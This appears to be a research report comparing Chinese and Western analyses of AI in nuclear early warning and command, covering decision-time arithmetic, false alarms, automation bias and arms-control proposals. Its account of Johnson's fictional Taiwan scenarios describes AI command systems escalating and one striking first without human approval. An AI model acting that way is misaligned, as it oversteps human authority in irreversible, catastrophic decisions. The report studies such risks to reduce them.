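For the 12-minute flight, the steps take 16 minutes without AI, so the state cannot launch before impact even if its leader decides instantly. A false alarm therefore could not lead to a launch before the supposed impact, when it would become clear that no warheads had arrived. With AI, the steps take exactly 12 minutes, so the state can launch in time, but only if its leader spends no time deciding. Faster processing makes the system more capable, but also more dangerous if the state now plans to launch on such warnings.

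Four minutes is probably an overestimate of the time AI could save, because software can't do anything until a satellite has seen the missile's plume. By the Pentagon's figures, China detects a launch after 90 seconds, and the alert reaches the command centre three to four minutes after launch. That leaves only about two minutes that AI could shorten, plus whatever time the command centre spends on its own analysis.

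An ICBM fired at Beijing from the northern United States would rise above the horizon of a radar in north-eastern China roughly 15 minutes after launch, around the middle of its flight. If leaders waited for radar confirmation before conferring, they would have 4 minutes to decide instead of 14. Acting on satellite warning alone would therefore save about ten minutes, more than twice what AI saves in the table. No algorithm can shorten the wait for radar, so the temptation to act without radar confirmation would remain.

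### Why the deadline depends on the plan

All these calculations assume that the state intends to launch before impact. If its leaders are willing to absorb the attack, they can wait the 30 minutes to find out whether the alarm was true, then take hours or days to respond. For this, the state needs some missiles and communications that would survive. It also needs surviving successors with the authority to order a launch, because an attack on the capital with 12 minutes' warning could kill the leaders.

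Launching makes more sense than waiting only if the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real, *B* the benefit of firing before the missiles are lost, and *C* the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Then *p* × *B* must be greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means that *p* must exceed *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*).

Suppose a country has enough mobile missiles and submarines to retaliate after any attack. Its leaders might consider a mistaken nuclear war 20 times worse than losing their silos, in which case they should launch early only if they are more than 95 per cent sure the attack is real (20 ÷ 21). Leaders of a country that would lose everything might consider that loss as bad as a mistaken war, which lowers their threshold to 50 per cent. In the earlier worked example, an alarm confirmed by two independent sensors had a 91 per cent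 chance of being real. The vulnerable country would launch on that alarm and the secure one would wait, even if both had the same warning systems and the same time to decide.

The missiles' readiness also matters. Analysts believe that for decades China stored most of its warheads separately from its missiles in peacetime. If joining them takes hours, a false alarm cannot lead to a launch within half an hour, even if leaders believe it. A force on high alert can launch in minutes, so its leaders have to decide whether to fire while the incoming missile is thought to be in flight.

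Zhou Bo warned in September 2024 that higher readiness among the major powers makes false alarms more likely. The link is indirect, because loading a warhead onto a Chinese missile does not change the error rate of an American satellite. The most likely explanation is that forces on high alert move and exercise more, which produces more events that a warning system could misread. Higher readiness also makes each false alarm more dangerous, even if the number of false alarms does not rise. Both risks exist without AI, and a government could undo much of the benefit of faster software by putting more of its missiles on alert.

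### American speed and the Chinese response

In a 2025 article in *Global Review*, Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao make the most detailed Chinese argument connecting AI with haste. They argue that American military AI threatens crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. They say AI could make the United States more tempted to launch a nuclear first strike, and that a crisis could escalate because commanders increasingly leave their judgment to machines.

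They argue that AI would make Chinese missile bases and ballistic missile submarines easier to find and destroy, and would improve the aircraft and missiles that carry American nuclear weapons. AI would also help the United States track and intercept whatever China fired back. They reason that a country with both these offensive and defensive advantages would have less to fear from retaliation and so a stronger motive to strike first.

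Ding and Jiang's examples give that conclusion little support. One is the MQ-25A, an uncrewed tanker aircraft that refuelled an F/A-18F fighter in flight in 2021. Another is Pathfinder, which NORAD and the US Northern Command use to analyse data from their northern warning radars. The software has been shown to detect and track small drones. A tanker extends a fighter's range but doesn't find hidden missile launchers, and tracking a small drone doesn't show that anyone could intercept a nuclear warhead in space. Ding and Jiang also cite the Missile Defense Agency's work on using machine learning to track targets and tell them apart. This is more relevant, but they don't show that it has shifted the balance.

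Ding and Jiang argue that the battlefield is speeding up and commanders will have to keep pace. In a nuclear crisis, a commander under great stress would have to decide very quickly, with more information than any person could absorb. An AI system, they write, would not be affected by stress and would process all of the information. They conclude that commanders may choose to cede some of their authority to AI, and that this could become normal in strategic competition even if a human formally keeps control of the launch.

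They give only one figure. They write that a team at Carnegie Mellon University, supported by the US military, used space assets, existing networks and AI to cut decision time from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. Their source is an October 2020 *Aviation Week* article. The US Army was then reporting the same improvement from Project Convergence, a desert exercise in Arizona, where it meant the time between detecting a target and firing at it. If the figure comes from that exercise, it concerns conventional targeting rather than nuclear decisions.

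More importantly, it measures how long a task takes, not how long anyone has. If AI made the five-minute assessment in the table 60 times faster, as in this example, it would take five seconds, and leaders facing a 30-minute missile flight would have almost 19 minutes to decide. The American figure is worrying for China because it means an attack could come sooner. If a Chinese radar could come under fire 20 seconds after an American sensor found it, its commander would have much less time to move it and might not know whether the strike was the start of an attempt to disarm China.

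Ding and Jiang also describe American experiments in using AI to predict an opponent's moves, including the movements of submarines and missiles that may carry nuclear warheads. They cite a newspaper report of predictions "days in advance". A reliable forecast would give leaders far more time than faster detection could, but it would also tempt them to act before the other side had launched anything. A mistaken forecast would also give them no expected time of impact, when they could discover the error by seeing that no missile had arrived.

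Despite these fears, Ding and Jiang want China to use intelligent technology to improve its own warning and command systems. They say this would allow more time for decisions, make analysis more accurate and reduce the risk of misjudgment from haste or technical faults. Their fears and their recommendation are consistent if American weapons shorten China's decision time and Chinese warning systems lengthen it. But better American warning systems should also give Washington more time, and Ding and Jiang do not apply their reasoning to the United States. They treat AI in American nuclear command mainly as a cause of escalation.

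Zhang Dongdong's 2022 article in the same journal covers both opaque systems and compressed decisions. The two problems make each other worse, because speed leaves less time to check an assessment and opacity makes checking take longer. If an officer in the 30-minute example received the AI's assessment four minutes sooner but needed six minutes to verify a result she could not explain, her leaders would have 12 minutes to decide, two fewer than without AI. If she skipped the verification, they would have 18 minutes but would know less about whether to believe the warning.

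In a passage of their 2021 article translated by Su and Yuan, Xu Jing and two colleagues also warn that a military AI system could make dangerous mistakes because it decides too fast or fails to adapt to the complexity of war. This worry applies most directly to systems that can act on their own decisions. In a warning centre, a quick answer is harmless if officers have to wait for data from a second sensor anyway.

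### Fear of losing the missiles

Leaders can feel pressed for time even without warning of an attack. In her 2019 essay *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence*, Cai argues that AI could help conventional weapons find and destroy nuclear forces, blurring the boundary between conventional and nuclear war. The threatened country might then use its nuclear weapons before it was disarmed, or in response to an attack that had destroyed only some of them. Cai adds that governments are more willing to threaten a conventional attack than a nuclear one, so this danger could arise in crises where nobody had made a nuclear threat.

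The pressure in such a case builds over days or weeks. Suppose, using invented figures, that a country has 100 mobile missile launchers and believes it needs 20 to deter its enemy. If conventional strikes destroy 5 per cent of the remaining launchers each day, it will have 20 left after about 31 days. If AI helps the attacker find three times as many, raising the daily loss to 15 per cent, that will take about ten days. The country's leaders would feel that they had lost three weeks, even though missiles were flying no faster and the warning system had worked perfectly. Using nuclear weapons to escape this pressure would break a no-first-use pledge.

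Cai thinks this kind of surveillance would affect China and Russia more than other countries because they rely mainly on mobile ICBMs. She acknowledges that the technology for recognising targets and combining sensor data remains extremely difficult to develop. But she writes that governments preoccupied with technological advantage often pay little attention to whether a tool works, and that "extreme panic about being overtaken by an adversary" drives them instead. Leaders in the example above would feel the same pressure even if they were wrong to believe they were losing 15 per cent of their launchers a day.

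Cai's later work explicitly links AI surveillance to shorter decision time, though it doesn't explain the link. In 2019 she wrote that using AI for surveillance and reconnaissance in a crisis might increase tensions and the chance of unexpected escalation. Her 2022 article with Dai Liting, in Su and Yuan's translation, contains nearly the same sentence but adds that this use might also "compress decision-making time". Since surveillance doesn't make missiles arrive sooner, the most plausible explanation is that a country whose hidden missiles have been found must quickly move them, use them or risk losing them. But the same article maintains that the major powers' weapons would survive a first strike, and if so, those powers would have much less reason to hurry.

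The Chinese authors who expect AI to matter mainly in conventional war are more dismissive of the danger. One passage that Su and Yuan translate says AI cannot fundamentally change the ability of American, Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons to survive an attack or get through missile defences. Another says AI could in theory improve reconnaissance against nuclear forces, but that in reality it is "not so simple".

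Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, explains that an attacker who locates a mobile launcher must still pass the location to a weapon, and the launcher may have moved before the weapon arrives. If a missile takes half an hour to arrive, a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. After 12 minutes, the area is about 450 square kilometres. Both areas are upper limits, because real roads would narrow the search. Faster or closer weapons help the attacker a great deal, but the attacker would still have to follow many trucks at once and keep updating the weapons in flight. Horowitz doubts that an attacker would trust such a plan, particularly against an enemy trying to hide.

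Horowitz nevertheless takes the fear of speed seriously. If AI makes conventional war much faster, he writes, countries may worry that they could lose before they had time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might then adopt launch on warning or pre-delegate launch authority to lower-ranking commanders. In the time budget, pre-delegation would save the three minutes that leaders spend conferring and some of the time it takes to send an order, but it would also remove those leaders from the decision, when the extra time was supposed to help them make it. Governments would make these changes in peacetime, perhaps years before a crisis, and Horowitz stresses that their perception of speed would matter more than the reality.

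According to a Chinese passage in Su and Yuan's collection, the prospect of losing an AI-driven war could lead a country to use tactical nuclear weapons to regain the initiative locally. Because that escalation would be deliberate, even a perfect warning system would not prevent it.

Horowitz also gives reasons to think these fears are exaggerated. Nuclear powers already plan for conventional defeat, including fast defeat, which would not necessarily destroy their ability to retaliate. He makes an exception for countries whose nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, because a conventional attack could disable both. China may well be one of these countries, which would make the speed of conventional war a stronger reason for concern there than his general argument suggests.

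### Two fictional wars over Taiwan

James Johnson, whose earlier work some Chinese analysts drew on, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2025) that AI can speed up military operations until people no longer have time to deliberate. He illustrates this with two fictional conflicts over Taiwan.

In the first scenario, set in 2030, a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel. China's AI-enabled command systems classify the collision as a deliberate provocation and recommend countermeasures, including surveillance drones and missile defences. Taiwan's systems classify these measures as aggression and automatically deploy coastal missile batteries. The people on both sides struggle with the number and speed of the recommendations, diplomacy falls behind, and a limited nuclear exchange follows within 48 hours.

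The people in this story have 48 hours, 96 times the 30-minute flight in the time budget, so they do not run out of missile-warning time. Someone could telephone the other side or switch a system off. The story is plausible only if each small decision has its own short deadline and nobody stops to consider the whole situation. This is a reasonable worry about faster operations, but quicker processing of satellite data would neither cause nor fix it.

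Johnson's other scenario begins with a Chinese invasion. The AI system on an American warship mistakes a reconnaissance flight by a swarm of drones for an attack and strikes first. China's systems recommend retaliation, including a limited nuclear demonstration, before the human operators fully understand the situation. The main failure is that people have let machines act without them. Giving the operators more time would help only if the systems had to wait for their approval.

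Johnson offers the scenarios as a way to explore how a conflict might develop. They are useful for that, but they can't show how likely a conflict is to develop that way, because Johnson decided what each machine would recommend and how each person would respond. He also cites a 2022 war game by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which each side crossed red lines that it did not know the other had. The war game is slightly better evidence, since real people made the choices, but it mostly supports the idea that governments misunderstand each other, with or without AI.

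### Would leaders use the extra minutes to think?

The Chinese reply to fears of compression, made in a 2021 article in the *Journal of Intelligence*, is that AI could screen incoming data faster and leave leaders more time. Cai similarly lists a lower risk of accidental or misinformed launch as a possible benefit of AI in early warning. This hope is not uniquely Chinese, since her table of effects draws on a 2018 workshop in Beijing, including talks by a Japanese and a Russian expert and the discussion there.

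Horowitz makes the same argument in psychological terms. Faster recognition of a launch could "buy back time" for leaders, who could then rely less on quick, intuitive thinking (what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1) and more on slower, more deliberate thinking (System 2). Horowitz claims only that this would reduce the pressure for a hasty decision "in theory", and he says that no empirical evidence yet settles the wider dispute over whether AI makes nuclear war more or less likely.

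The experiments on automation bias do not fill this gap. The student who simulated a crisis with North Korea gave every participant one minute and 45 seconds, so the results can't show whether people with four more minutes would have launched less often. A study that varied the time would be easy to run, though the participants would still know that their decisions had no consequences.

Robert Gates, a former CIA director, describes a false alarm in his memoir *From the Shadows* (1996). A call at three in the morning woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, with a report that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way. He asked for confirmation, and a second call raised the number to 2,200. By then he was convinced that the United States had to retaliate. About a minute before he planned to telephone Carter, he learned in a third call that other warning systems had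 detected nothing. Gates connects the episode with the exercise data of November 1979.

In January 1995, Russian radar detected a research rocket that Norway had launched to study the northern lights. Norway had told the Russian government in advance, but the radar crews had not received the notice. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin and his nuclear briefcase, and subsided when the rocket's path showed it was not heading for Russia. Experts disagree about how close, if at all, Russia came to a nuclear launch.

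In both cases, time helped because new evidence arrived. There is little sign that anyone corrected the mistake by reasoning alone, and Brzezinski seems to have grown more certain of the attack while he waited. Faster assessment by AI does not make new evidence arrive sooner, which matters for the claim that AI gives decision-makers more time.

A faster warning system can make a mistaken launch more likely if leaders use it to decide sooner instead of waiting longer. Suppose that, in the 30-minute example, news exposing a false alarm reaches the leaders 12 minutes after the supposed launch. If they wait until the last possible moment, they will decide at minute 22 with or without AI, and the news will reach them first. If they instead decide five minutes after they finish conferring, then without AI they decide at minute 13, just after learning that the alarm was false. With AI, they start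 four minutes earlier and decide at minute 9, before the news arrives.

Whether AI gives leaders useful time therefore depends on what makes them decide. Those who act only at the deadline can spend the extra minutes waiting for radar or calling another government, but those who act as soon as they feel sure may act sooner, particularly if the AI's assessment made them sure. Horowitz notes that officers who trust a good system too little may also not use the time it saves to discover that a warning is false. No published evidence shows which of these responses would be most common among the few people who would have to make the decision.

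## How the Chinese arguments compare with Western ones

Chinese and Western authors describe the same four dangers of AI in nuclear warning, sometimes in nearly the same words. Their agreement is stronger evidence that the dangers are real if they reached their conclusions independently than if they relied on the same sources. The two literatures differ in whose warning system they discuss, which danger they put first, what evidence they use and what they expect of human control.

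### Borrowed and homegrown arguments

According to Su and Yuan, the PLA analysts Wen Lihao and Long Kun followed James Johnson's 2019 article about the "AI-cyber nexus" when they listed nuclear uses for AI in 2020. Their list covers only benefits: better command systems and target tracking and identification for missile defence, more accurate delivery of nuclear missiles, and stronger resistance to jamming and spoofing. The extract contains no warning about false alarms, so it doesn't show that Chinese fears of them came from Johnson.

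In a May 2026 policy brief, Yuan lists almost the same items in almost the same order when describing American military AI "from Beijing's perspective". His footnote credits a 2026 paper by Peter Hays for the Federation of American Scientists, so he may have taken the list from another source. Either way, this apparently Chinese view of American AI closely matches a list that Chinese analysts took from a Western scholar. Yuan adds that these advances would undermine crisis stability and drive an arms race, but the footnote for that claim reads only "Chinese sources here".

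Some of the repetition is among Chinese authors. Luo Xi wrote in 2019 that autonomous weapons combined with offensive cyber weapons could attack an enemy's warheads, delivery vehicles, command systems or infrastructure. Han Hongtao's 2022 article contains almost the same sentence in Chinese, with "hostile countries" changed to "hostile forces". Either Han drew on Luo or both drew on a third text. Counting the two articles as separate support for the claim would overstate how many people have thought it through.

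Chinese authors also take their real cases from abroad, because they have no public Chinese case to use. The *PLA Daily* and a World Economic Forum article (2018) on RAND's report about AI and nuclear war both use the Soviet false alarm of 1983.

The arguments most likely to have originated in China concern Chinese technology. Su and Yuan treat Zhao Wei's complaint about small samples as evidence of a bottleneck in China. They also report a worry that the Chinese AI industry, including its critical military applications, relies largely on American technology. Qi Haotian's argument about the "nesting" of AI and Xiao Qian's about failures that look like hostile acts have no obvious Western source, but it is much harder to show that an idea is original than that it was borrowed.

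Of these, Zhao's complaint about scarce data is probably the best independent support for a Western argument. His group was trying to make command systems work, not studying nuclear strategy, and it reached the same conclusion as the strategists.

### Whose system and which danger

American authors such as Shanahan often write about American systems, while Chinese authors write mostly about competitors. Chinese authors study the United States as a model as well as a threat. In a 2022 article on the U.S. Army's command systems, for example, Wang Yuanhang recommends learning from DARPA. He admits that the Chinese army's command systems once developed like separate "chimneys" because there was no effective overall plan.

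Chinese authors can therefore publish criticism of their own military, at least about past faults in conventional command. Their silence on Chinese nuclear warning is probably due more to the subject's secrecy than to a general reluctance to criticize their own side.

The arguments about scarce data and opaque models apply to China's warning systems as well as American ones, since neither country has recorded a nuclear attack. The argument that AI would help an attacker disarm its victim applies much more strongly to China. AI Frontiers puts the stockpiles at about 600 Chinese warheads and 3,700 American ones. An attack that destroyed 90 per cent of each would leave China with 60 and the United States with 370, while one that destroyed 98 per cent would leave them with 12 and 74. These percentages are hypothetical, and real losses would depend on where the weapons were, but they show why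 the same improvement in surveillance alarms Beijing more than Washington.

This helps explain why many Chinese authors put the loss of second-strike capability first. In his 2022 article, Zhang Dongdong calls this loss AI's most destabilising effect on nuclear deterrence. He fears "unilateral assured destruction" (单方面确保摧毁), in which only one side could destroy the other. He writes that even a country with no plan to strike first might want that ability as a bargaining chip.

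Western authors give more space to accidents than Chinese authors do, but their concerns overlap. The World Economic Forum summarised the RAND report's premise as a fear that computers would both upset the basic rules of deterrence and lead people into terrible decisions. Horowitz, an American, thinks second-strike capability matters most. Chen Xi, Ge Tengfei and Song Daoqing warn in one article about both false alarms and threats to retaliatory forces.

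The two dangers are also connected, because a government that fears losing its missiles may adopt launch on warning. Chinese authors tend to start with the vulnerable missiles and Western authors with the false alarm, but they are often describing the same way an accidental war could begin.

### Whether China worries less about false alarms

Some Western research suggests that China worries less about false alarms than about missed attacks. This view is based largely on Saalman's 2018 review of Chinese technical writing and on Richter and Tom's reading of PLA texts. Testing it requires comparing similar kinds of writers, because engineers, scholars and government spokesmen have different reasons to mention false alarms.

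There is little sign of a difference between Chinese and Western scholars. Chen, Ge and Song expect AI to increase false alarms greatly, and Wu Xiaolong's group expects more accidents and mistakes. According to the headline of Zhang Gaosheng's April 2025 article, combining AI with nuclear weapons was increasing the risk of misjudgment. Misjudgment covers more than false alarms, but the headline suggests that Zhang is not concerned only with missed attacks.

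The evidence on engineers is harder to interpret. Chinese military engineers have studied the sources of false alarms on infrared satellites in detail, which counts against the generalisation. The 2018 review found more interest in missed attacks, but according to Richter and Tom's summary, it compared the Chinese work with that of American military analysts. In any country, analysts who write about strategy may worry more about false alarms than engineers do. A fair test would apply the same count to American engineering papers.

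The difference is clearest in official texts. China's white papers promise early warning and rapid response, and the 2020 PLA textbook hardly mentions false alarms. In October 1980, by contrast, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater issued a public report on the American false alarms, and researchers have used such documents ever since. A Chinese officer who knew of a similar incident could not publish an account of it, so China's official silence about false alarms is weak evidence that its planners do not fear them.

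Its emphasis on rapid response is better evidence, because the government chose to advertise it. The generalisation describes China's official statements about its nuclear forces fairly well, but its scholars' views poorly. Nobody outside the warning system knows which error its officers fear more.

### Essays, algorithms and experiments

Most of the Chinese texts are either conceptual arguments by scholars, who rarely say which algorithm would fail or how often, or technical papers by engineers, who rarely say what a leader would do with the result. Western writing has the same gap between technical and conceptual work, but some Western authors have tried to fill it with experiments on people. The extracts from Su and Yuan contain no such experiment, so the Chinese arguments about over-reliance depend on evidence from elsewhere.

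The Western experiments do not establish how readily Chinese warning officers would defer to a machine. Their training, and the penalty for contradicting a superior, may make them more or less likely to do so than the groups that Western researchers have tested. Chinese researchers could run similar experiments with military students, as American researchers did at West Point, although the armed forces might not let them publish the results.

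Western researchers also study China's military procurement. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the PLA, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is only limited evidence that China is not building a system to decide on nuclear launches, because the PLA would be unlikely to advertise such a project. It is even weaker evidence about whether China uses AI in nuclear warning, because a contract for software that filters satellite images would not count as a nuclear decision project, even if the images later reached a nuclear warning centre.

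### What humans are supposed to control

Both governments say that humans must stay in control, but their statements cover different things. Saalman quotes or summarises all four statements below.

| Statement | What humans must control | Does this include assessing a warning? |
|---|---|---|
| China's position paper, 2021 | "Relevant weapon systems" | Unclear, and the paper does not explicitly mention nuclear weapons |
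| U.S. Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to start or end nuclear use | Probably, because a warning informs the decision |
| Xi and Biden, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Not explicitly |
| China's arms control white paper, November 2025 | "Relevant weapon systems" | Unclear, for the same reason as in 2021 |

The most important difference for nuclear warning is the word "informing" in the American wording. The United States, Britain and France have also used the word in a joint statement. A report of incoming missiles almost certainly informs a decision to retaliate, but the American wording doesn't specify how much the human must do.

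Shanahan, writing in September 2025, saw the agreement between Xi and Biden as a sign of growing international consensus. Two months later, China's white paper returned to the more general wording of 2021. Saalman sees this as evidence that China's position is ambiguous and could change. The white paper covers military AI in general and does not withdraw the 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons, so it may just repeat an established phrase. But a government that wanted to reinforce that commitment could easily have restated it there.

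American policy has become less clear too. Saalman notes that the Trump administration issued no official nuclear posture review in 2025 and that its AI Action Plan puts competitiveness ahead of regulation. China did not support the declaration on responsible military AI that dozens of countries endorsed in 2024. Yuan cites a Reuters report that both China and the United States had declined to join the latest declaration by February 2026.

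Some of the strictest expert positions are Chinese. Long Kun, who helped compile the 2020 list of nuclear uses for AI, co-wrote a 2022 article calling on nuclear states to prohibit AI in nuclear command and control. By contrast, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) warned in a January 2024 article that without clear guidance, the United States might miss valuable opportunities to use AI in this role. CNAS recommended combining machine speed with the flexibility of human judgment, and said AI could improve warning if its users kept exercising their own judgment. Sun Chenghao, who considers a total ban unrealistic, is closer to this American view than to Long's.

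### The sceptics

Su and Yuan reproduce three extracts that are sceptical about AI's effect on nuclear deterrence. Two are from a 2020 article by Jia Zifang and Wang Dong, and the third is from a 2022 article by Cai Cuihong and Dai Liting. All four authors expect the major powers' weapons to remain able to survive an attack, and Jia and Wang conclude that the strategic balance between those powers will not fundamentally change.

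Yuan reports similar confidence among Chinese experts and gives three reasons for it. States harden their missile silos against nearby explosions, conceal their mobile launchers and submarines, and keep more weapons and communications links than they need. AI mainly threatens concealment, and Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng suggested in their CISS report that a country could respond to AI by strengthening its silos.

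In the earlier example, a country has 100 mobile launchers and needs 20 to deter its enemy. If the enemy can find half of them and destroys 80 per cent of those it finds, 60 will survive. If AI enables it to find 80 per cent, 36 will survive, which is still enough. If AI raises both figures to 95 per cent, only about 10 will survive. The sceptics are right that a large improvement in surveillance need not disarm a country, but their conclusion depends on the attacker continuing to miss enough launchers or failing to destroy enough of those it finds.

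Stability also depends on leaders believing that their weapons will survive an attack. China's work on early warning counterstrike suggests that its planners do not want to rely entirely on their weapons surviving.

In the June 2026 commentary in AI Frontiers, the American defence analyst Peter Singer argues that no government is likely to let AI decide on a nuclear launch. He says that there is no training data for nuclear war, that an adversary could manipulate the AI's inputs, and that American law calls for a human in the loop. His main reason is that political leaders would not give up the most important decision of their lives. He thinks authoritarian leaders are even less likely to do so, and points out that in China the chairman of the Central Military Commission holds the authority to launch.

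Su and Yuan write that the Communist Party's insistence on controlling the army may limit some of the risks in China. This is a good reason to doubt that Beijing would automate a launch. But it does not protect Xi Jinping from a wrong assessment by officers who trusted a machine, and strict central control could put more people between the sensor and him.

Singer also argues that armies need AI to find a needle in a moving haystack, while nuclear weapons are for burning down a haystack whose location everyone knows. The comparison works for attacks on fixed targets, but warning is much more like looking for the needle, because the software has to pick out a missile's plume among thousands of harmless heat sources.

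Singer largely agrees with Chinese authors about the dangers that concern them most. He expects AI to make war between humans more likely through arms races, misperception and weapons that leave less time to decide. He writes that AI-generated fakes have already misled the leaders of nuclear powers and that the first clash between two military AI systems may come during a real crisis. His claim that hypersonic weapons cut decision time to single digits is less convincing for countries with infrared warning satellites.

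Among the Chinese sceptics, Jia and Wang doubt that AI will expose hidden missiles, while Singer, on the Western side, doubts that leaders will let a machine decide whether to launch. Even if both arguments are right, an AI warning system could still produce many false alarms, and officers might not recognise them.

### Three attempts at a comparison

CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) starts with the rivalry between the United States, Russia and China. It argues that China's military build-up has led to a more volatile nuclear order with three main powers instead of two, and it considers the simultaneous advances in AI within that rivalry. Colin Kahl, one of its four authors, also co-wrote the article that Yuan cites on the talks between Brookings and Tsinghua, so at least one of them is familiar with the Chinese debate.

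Yuan judges that Chinese views on the benefits and risks of AI in nuclear forces are "in line with" Western debates, including on the need to keep humans in control. Citing both the CNAS report and the July 2021 *PLA Daily* article, he says the danger depends on how much control humans retain, whether an AI system becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI favours attack or defence. Yuan also co-wrote the 2023 study with Su, and the conclusion of his 2026 brief uses much of the same wording, so his judgment does not independently confirm the study's.

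Yuan and CNAS differ most on the source of the instability. In the CNAS account, China's growing arsenal is one of two developments that make the problem urgent. The Chinese authors Yuan summarises worry that American surveillance and missile defence will upset a delicate balance, and he describes China's arsenal as small though expanding. China's buildup and the American systems could each be seen as a response to the other. The order of events does not settle which is the cause, because American missile defence is older than China's new silos, but China built many of those silos before the current generation of AI.

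Saalman compares China, the United States and India, and finds that the United States has released the most official information on AI and nuclear weapons, with China "a distant second". She also concludes that China and the United States have both made significant progress in putting AI into nuclear and nuclear-related equipment. Her examples for China include guidance for the DF-26 missile and better situational awareness in radars and early warning platforms.

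This seems to contradict the consensus that Yuan reports among Chinese experts, who see no clear indication that nuclear states intend to apply AI to their nuclear weapons. The consensus is also in some tension with Yuan's own statement that those states are integrating AI into NC3. Much of the disagreement comes from what each author counts as nuclear. Saalman's "nuclear-related" category includes drones and missiles that can carry either kind of warhead, while the Chinese consensus seems to concern only the nuclear weapons themselves. A radar that uses AI to track aircraft and missiles could therefore support Saalman's position without contradicting the Chinese experts.

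They also disagree about how much outsiders can learn. Yuan says public information about AI in China's nuclear forces is hard to find. Saalman thinks technical, media and industry reports reveal enough about particular functions, such as guidance or surveillance, to give governments something comparable to discuss. Her approach is probably more useful for identifying where AI might enter a warning system. But a report that a radar uses AI doesn't show how often the radar is wrong, or whether an officer must check a second sensor before believing it.

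## What Chinese experts propose and which risks it would reduce

### The 2024 statement on human control

On 16 November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), repeats those words. In the June 2026 collection by 肖 and colleagues, Sun Chenghao of CISS calls the agreement an important "red line" (红线).

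The statement rules out the worst arrangement, which is letting a machine launch nuclear weapons on its own. In the first section's example, a machine that launched on every false alarm would start a nuclear war after about ten years on average, while leaders who believed 1 in 100 false alarms would start one after about a thousand years. But there is no public evidence that either government planned to let a machine launch, so the statement mostly confirmed what both already preferred.

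The 2024 statement mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it does not cover the assessment of warnings. Shanahan explains that American doctrine divides nuclear command into force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. Assessing a missile warning belongs mainly to situation monitoring. If an AI system wrongly reported an attack and offered a president only options for launching, she would still comply with the statement by choosing one of them.

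According to Shanahan, the State Department's first draft of an international declaration on military AI called for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

Broader wording would still need definitions. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) find wide agreement that humans should control nuclear decisions, but no clear definition of the actions this covers. They add that in China "NC3" refers mainly to software and applications for command and control, while the American term also includes situational awareness. A joint promise about AI in NC3 might therefore apply to satellite warning data in the United States but not in China.

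### Assessing the risk at each step

Sun considers a complete ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic and would instead build on the 2024 statement. He suggests asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle, taking it to the United Nations, and perhaps extending it to conventional weapons powerful enough to serve as a deterrent.

Sun's more original proposal is to divide nuclear weapons systems and possible conflicts into steps of deployment and decision. The two sides would identify the risks at each step and then agree on more red lines. Sun gives no example, but for missile warning the result might look like this.

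| Step | What the AI could get wrong | A possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering satellite data | It discards a missile's plume as clutter | Keep the raw data where an officer can see it |
| Combining satellite and radar | It hides the fact that one sensor detected nothing | Show the two readings separately |
| Assessing an attack | It gives a confident answer that nobody can check | Never raise the alert level on the AI's assessment alone |
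| Preparing options | It leaves out the option of waiting | Always include waiting |

Rules like these would reduce false alarms and automation bias by preserving the evidence an officer needs to contradict the machine. They would also make some deceptions easier to detect. They also show that the dispute over a ban is partly about its scope. A government could forbid AI to assess attacks but still let it filter satellite data, which would give Long Kun, who wants a prohibition, some of what he asks for.

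Secrecy is the main obstacle. Sun acknowledges that nuclear weapons are too sensitive for much openness in the short term and that verification is difficult. He therefore advises the governments to spread the principles they already share before attempting detailed military talks. A map of where AI is used in China's warning chain would also show an intruder where to look. The two sides could avoid this problem by analysing a hypothetical warning system together, then each applying the lessons privately to its own.

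Neither country could then check whether the other had applied these measures. That matters less than in most arms control, because a state that avoids false alarms protects itself as well as its rival. If the United States keeps its satellite and radar readings separate, China is safer even if it never finds out. Time pressure would be the main temptation to cheat, since checks take minutes and a military that plans to launch before impact may decide that it doesn't have time for them.

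### A narrow channel for AI incidents

Qi Haotian of Peking University proposes a communication channel for accidents and anomalies linked to AI, modelled on the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. He wants to keep its task as narrow as possible, limiting it to establishing whether a dangerous anomaly is real, confined to one place, a partial loss of function, disguised or still spreading. Resolving the crisis and assigning blame in real time would fall outside that task.

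Both sides would agree in advance on a template for the minimum information to exchange:

- the period in which the incident happened
- the departments it affected
- the sender's initial confidence about who or what caused it
- possible signs of disguise
- the steps the sender has taken to contain it

In the earlier Taiwan example, Chinese technicians found an unfamiliar program on a radar server, and China disconnected the server and dispersed its missiles. Through Qi's channel, Beijing could tell Washington that one data centre had a problem, that the cause was unknown and that it had isolated the server. American officials would then have an explanation for the missile movements other than preparation for an attack. Because messages sent through the channel would not assign blame, China could report the problem without accusing the United States, and the United States could reply without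 admitting to espionage.

But a government preparing an attack might send the same message. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that China is preparing to attack. If China would always send the message when it was not planning an attack, and would send it 80 per cent of the time when it was, the message lowers Washington's estimate only to about 8 per cent. If the message includes details that Washington can check, and an attacker could fake them convincingly only 10 per cent of the time, the estimate falls to about 1 per cent. The time of the incident and the containment measures are therefore probably the most useful entries in Qi's template, since the other side may be able to compare them with its own observations.

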